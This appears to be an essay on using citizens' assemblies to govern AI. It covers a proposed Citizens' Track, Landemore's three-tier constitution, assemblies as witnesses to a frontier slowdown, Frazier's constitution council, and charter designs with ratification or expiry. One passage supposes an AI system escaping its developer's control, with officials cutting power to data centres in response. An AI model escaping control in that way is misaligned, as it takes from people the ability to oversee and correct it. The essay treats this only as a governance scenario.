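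In July 2026 Wilson and three co-authors proposed a Citizens' Track on AI, similar to the one Brazil launched for climate at COP30. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) calls for community assemblies on AI around the world, alongside deliberation across borders. It asks the leaders of international AI governance to create "docking points", where officials would hear, consider and engage with the results. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) stresses that this should be a two-way dialogue. The officials' obligation would be close to the reasoned response that the OECD recommends for national assemblies, and governments would still make the decisions.

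Community assemblies need not be mini-publics selected by lottery. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies. The three differ in how organisers recruit people and what the meetings produce. The first two can reach people whom a lottery would miss, but their combined results would not be an estimate of world opinion. If 300 assemblies each sent ten recommendations, whoever ran the docking point that received them would have to reduce 3,000 recommendations to something a delegate could read, and would have a great deal of control over the agenda.

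The paper was launched in Geneva at an official side event of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Davies's (2026) *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* had urged the Dialogue to make use of people's wish to take part in debates about AI. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's list of recurring themes includes gaps between countries in access to AI, the protection of children, and "multistakeholder engagement". This phrase usually means engaging with companies, charities and universities, so campaigners cannot count it as a commitment to involve people chosen by lottery.

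At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. The goal was for hundreds of community assemblies to feed into the next Global Dialogue, and in September the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for them. The Track is still far from having any authority, but the evidence from the two global assemblies supports its modest aims better than it would support a claim to decide for humanity.

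### A constitution in three tiers

Landemore has a more ambitious plan. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for using lotteries in AI governance. She would still prefer in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but fears that there may not be time. Her 2026 plan therefore starts with the quickest method and adds slower ones:

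1. AI models consult people worldwide and, within months, draft a short statement of what a large share of humanity wants AI to do and never do. Organisers can break the results down by region so that an average does not hide real disagreements.
2. People deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies meet in every country and region, ideally with referendums, and send their results to a global assembly. That assembly can ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

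Landemore proposes that the global assembly decide the final text, which she wants to bind only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who flouted it would damage their own reputation. She names the United Nations as the natural convener of the final assembly, partly to keep the companies that started the process from controlling it.

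The comparison with the Universal Declaration also shows how much the assembly would depend on states. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Governments took until 1966 to agree on two treaties that turned most of it into law, which came into force in 1976. A citizens' text would start without a vote by governments, and if it also took 28 years to gain legal force, it would come far too late for the emergency Landemore describes.

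She also expects countries or companies that stayed out to be at a disadvantage, because they could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. The assembly has no chips to withhold, so the governments and companies that control the supply would have to impose the penalty. It would hurt countries that import chips much more than the United States. A text with no legal force could then bind weak states in practice while strong ones ignored it.

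The interim draft is more worrying than the final assembly. Developers could train their models on it within months, whereas the third tier would need years, public money and the cooperation of many governments. If the third tier never met, the world would be left with a constitution that developers' own models had drafted from users' answers. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the draft becomes permanent, but she also says there may not be time for them. The organisers could guard against this by giving the draft an expiry date and having developers agree to that date before the consultation starts.

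### An assembly as a witness to a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress at the frontier of AI. He promised outside evaluators ongoing access to his company's systems, similar to the access employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the race will continue anyway, because each laboratory fears its rivals, and the United States and China each fear that slowing down would give the other the advantage.

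They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag, enough to feed them all for days, if everyone stays at their post. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so one leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. The stag stands for frontier AI development that is slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one laboratory or country could gain by racing ahead.

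Some numbers show how much trust this requires. Suppose that a laboratory values a shared slowdown at 4 and racing at 3, and that slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. If $p$ is the chance that all its rivals slow down, it should slow down only if

$$4p>3, \quad\text{or}\quad p>0.75.$$

If five rivals are each 90 percent likely, independently, to keep to the agreement, $p$ is $0.9^5\approx 0.59$ and the laboratory races. If each is 95 percent likely, $p$ is about 0.77 and the laboratory slows down. A small loss of trust can therefore end the slowdown even though everyone would prefer it to continue.

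Landemore and Tang conclude that the participants need assurance more than they need a world government to coerce them, and that assurance requires both verification and a witness all sides find credible. They think evaluators who are engaged by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They look instead to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

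A witness is useful only if it would usually notice cheating. Suppose that a laboratory thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rivals are slowing down. The assembly always confirms a real slowdown, but it also confirms a fake one in a share $m$ of cases. After a favourable report, the laboratory should believe that the slowdown is real with probability

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4m}.$$

This is above 0.75 only if $m$ is less than a half, so an assembly that misses most cheating would not help, even if the lottery is fair and the members are sincere.

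The members could not inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. They could still find out who paid the evaluators, ask what the evaluators had been unable to see, and publicly report any refusal to cooperate. People with no shares in an AI company and no government post may be more believable in that role than shareholders or officials. But governments would probably distrust members from rival countries, and a member from an authoritarian country might be afraid to report that her own government was cheating.

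Acting as a witness requires less authority than any other use proposed for a global assembly, because nobody has a duty to obey a witness. A thousand people can truthfully report that a laboratory has broken its promise without having any right to decide for the other 8.2 billion, and a later assembly can correct a mistaken report.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5, because the winner would dominate everyone else, a laboratory or country would do better by racing even if it were certain its rivals were slowing down. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance would not be enough. President Trump apparently sees the race that way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that his administration has rejected calls for a slowdown.

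Landemore and Tang would reply that a temporary lead might ruin whoever holds it too. If they are right about the danger, an assembly that publicised it could help change how leaders see the race, though it could not make them agree. Hendrix found that in five polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording and did not cover whether people would accept a global assembly's judgment, but the results suggest that a government that refused to cooperate with the assembly might face opposition at home.

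### A council whose choices last two years

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan for the United States. It proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected citizens serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions for AI models but would not write them. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate texts.

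A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train the models it sold to the government on one of the three constitutions. They would stay in place for two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behaved. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate before the two years were up, the center could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

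The council's choice would be more than advice, because it would take effect without another body's approval. Like a jury, the council would exercise power delegated by the government. Developers could refuse to meet the standard by giving up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. He thinks large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

The council would have less influence if the companies' own texts dominated the pool. A laboratory whose existing constitution was among the three could adopt it and change nothing. Frazier could reduce this problem by having the council commission at least one candidate from people with no ties to a developer. Experts from government and industry would also compile the briefing material, which would give them much the same influence as the expert committee had in 2021.

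People outside the United States would have no say, although many of them use American models. A global council could not copy the plan directly, since no world government buys AI for everyone. A group of governments could adopt the same purchasing rule and let a shared assembly choose the constitutions. Each government would delegate only the authority over its own purchases, and any of them could leave. The AI charter, by contrast, would govern every advanced system, including those of developers who never wanted a government contract.

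### Smaller places, longer-lived groups and narrower tasks

Stefaan Verhulst, who studies how governments use data, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, prefer local assemblies on AI to a global one. Local assemblies have practical advantages. A city council can delegate a decision it controls, such as whether schools may use AI to mark exams, and residents can vote the council out if it ignores them or delegates badly. Everyone can speak the same language, and people who were not selected may know somebody who was.

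Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes a precedent from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 residents argued about whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards instead of a ban, and these closely resembled the ones scientists had proposed. Observer credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry to the city. The rules may have helped, but companies also had good reason to locate near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

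City officials picked the board's members, so it was not a mini-public. The case still shows that people without scientific training can regulate a frightening technology sensibly. But local authority worked because the laboratory and the people who would catch any disease that escaped from it were both in Cambridge, whereas an AI model trained in one city can do harm anywhere. Local assemblies in places such as Snohomish County in Washington State, which Rose lists among the current efforts, could guide how their own communities use AI, but they could not forbid another country to give AI systems command of its army.

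An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues for enduring publics over mini-publics such as citizens' assemblies. This is a serious point when commitments are permanent, because an assembly disbands after its report, as British Columbia's did, whereas a trade union or a patients' association can notice ten years later that a promise has been broken and campaign about it. Such groups are not a cross-section of the population and often attract people with strong opinions, so they would be a poor substitute for an assembly chosen by lottery when estimating what everyone would think. They would be much better at finding out what was going wrong under the charter, though this would help only if someone still had the power to fix it.

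*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving assemblies only the tasks that suit them. They would set limits in advance that officials must observe when responding to a sudden event, and could judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Officials would then already know what people were willing to accept in an emergency, when there may be no time to deliberate.

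Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and officials have six hours to respond. An assembly held the year before has authorized them to cut power to data centres but not to shut down the telephone network. The officials choose which data centres to disconnect, and a later assembly examines whether they kept to the limits. Assembly members never have to make a technical decision under pressure, but they depend on a government that has agreed to the limits and could abandon them when they matter most.

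This division of work would also help with the AI charter. An assembly may be well placed to say that a human should remain responsible for killing, but much less so to define "command". It could approve the principle and review every few years how others had applied it. A permanent charter would need the definition from the start and could be reviewed but not corrected.

### The charter under an assembly alone

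The effect that ratification and expiry would have is easiest to see with the rest of the example unchanged. A thousand members still vote 65 percent to 35 percent for the charter, with its clauses on weapons and armed forces.

In the simplest design, the assembly's vote is final and the charter has no expiry date. Nobody has delegated power to the members, and neither a fair lottery nor their informed opinion gives them the authority to bind people who were not selected. The organisers may have steered the result, and nobody can correct a mistake later.

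The assembly would also have no way to put the charter into effect. A laboratory could decline to train its models on it, and a government with its own laboratory could order that laboratory not to. They could refuse until the charter was built into AI systems strong enough to enforce it. After that, nobody could refuse, including the laboratories that had installed it. The laboratories' decision to install the charter would therefore matter more than the members' vote. Companies could also wait for an assembly to produce clauses they liked and then cite it as their mandate.

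### Adding referendums or a treaty

In a second design, the assembly proposes the charter and the world's voters decide whether to adopt it, under a double threshold like British Columbia's. Every adult able to vote would have an equal say, including those who ended up on the losing side. Voters could reject a bad draft but not change its wording, so whoever controlled the drafting would still have considerable power.

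Governments could ratify the charter by treaty instead, or as well. This would give it legal force, but only in the countries that joined. The drafters would also have to decide which countries must ratify the charter before it took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. Requiring ratification by every country with a leading AI laboratory would let any one of them block the charter, but without that requirement the most important laboratories might be outside it.

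A treaty is also an odd way to make something permanent. Under international law, the parties can end any treaty if they all agree, and many treaties let a single country withdraw. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If AI systems kept enforcing the charter after every party had agreed to end it, they would be acting against the authority that gave it legal force.

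Ratification therefore does a lot for the living and nothing for anyone who comes later.

### Adding an expiry date and a new assembly

In a third design, the assembly's decision is final for twenty years. The charter then lapses unless a newly drawn assembly renews it, with or without changes. Frazier's council works roughly this way, with a much shorter term. People born after the first vote can serve on a later assembly once they are adults, and its members can use twenty years of evidence about how the charter has worked.

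Drawing a second assembly also protects against bad luck in the first draw. If 48 percent of people worldwide supported the charter, a random assembly of 1,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of wrongly adopting it by a bare majority. If opinion did not change, the chance of two independent assemblies both doing so would be about 1 percent. A second assembly would not give this protection against recruitment bias if its organisers repeated the methods of the first.

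The price is that a good rule may lapse. If 52 percent of the world wanted to keep the charter, an assembly of 100 would fail to produce a majority for renewal about 38 percent of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 about 11 percent of the time. Frequent votes add to the danger. With a 95 percent chance of renewal each time, a charter with twenty-year terms would get through the four renewals it needs to last a century with probability

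$$0.95^4\approx 0.81.$$

With two-year terms it would need 49 renewals, and the probability would be only about 0.08. Frazier's short term is sensible for rules about a chatbot's tone and conduct, which developers need to update often, but it would be reckless for a ban on weapons that could kill millions.

The assembly could give its clauses different defaults. The ban on such weapons could stay in force unless both a new assembly and a worldwide vote approved lifting it, while the clause on armed forces could lapse unless a new assembly renewed it. People could later change either clause, but an unlucky draw of members or a failure to convene the assembly would not remove the protection against catastrophe.

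Reconfirmation can also go wrong if an assembly renews the AI charter permanently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its parties were to decide at a conference whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries can still withdraw from that treaty, but an assembly given the same choice could deprive later assemblies of a vote on the charter. The first charter should therefore limit how long any renewal can last.

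Expiry works only if the AI systems stop enforcing the charter when it isn't renewed. They would need to distinguish a genuine decision not to renew from a forged one, since anyone who could forge it could remove the safeguards. But if their checks against forgery were too strict, they might reject a real decision and keep enforcing the charter. Having the count watched by a witness credible to all sides, of the kind Landemore and Tang want, might be as valuable here as in a slowdown.

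People in power might also be less willing to listen by then. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of citizens' assemblies and other lottery-based government, takes up a warning by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They fear that once AI can replace human workers, powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil money can ignore their citizens. If that happened, a government or laboratory that liked the charter could keep enforcing it after an assembly had let it lapse, and the public would have little power to stop it.

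| | Assembly alone | Assembly, then referendums or a treaty | Assembly, then expiry and a new assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was represented? | Partly passes: a sample of living adults | Passes for living adults who can vote freely; weaker under a treaty | Partly passes: a sample of each generation of adults in turn |
| Who controlled the process? | Fails if developers or governments set the question and drafted the clauses | Partly passes: voters or governments can reject the draft | Partly passes: new members can reopen it, if new organisers let them |
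| Why must outsiders comply? | Fails | Largely passes for voters and for states that join; fails for later people | Fails, because nobody outside either assembly has agreed |
| Who can correct a mistake? | Fails | Fails if the charter is permanent | Passes if AI systems obey the new decision |
| Who could still refuse? | Any laboratory or state, until the charter is built in | States that do not ratify, and laboratories based there | Any laboratory or state at the start, and whoever controls the systems at expiry |

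The last two designs could work well together. An assembly could draft the charter, voters and governments could ratify it for twenty years, and a new assembly could then propose keeping or changing it before another vote. A state could still refuse to join, and a laboratory could move there. Knowing that their successors could leave might make voters and governments more willing to join.
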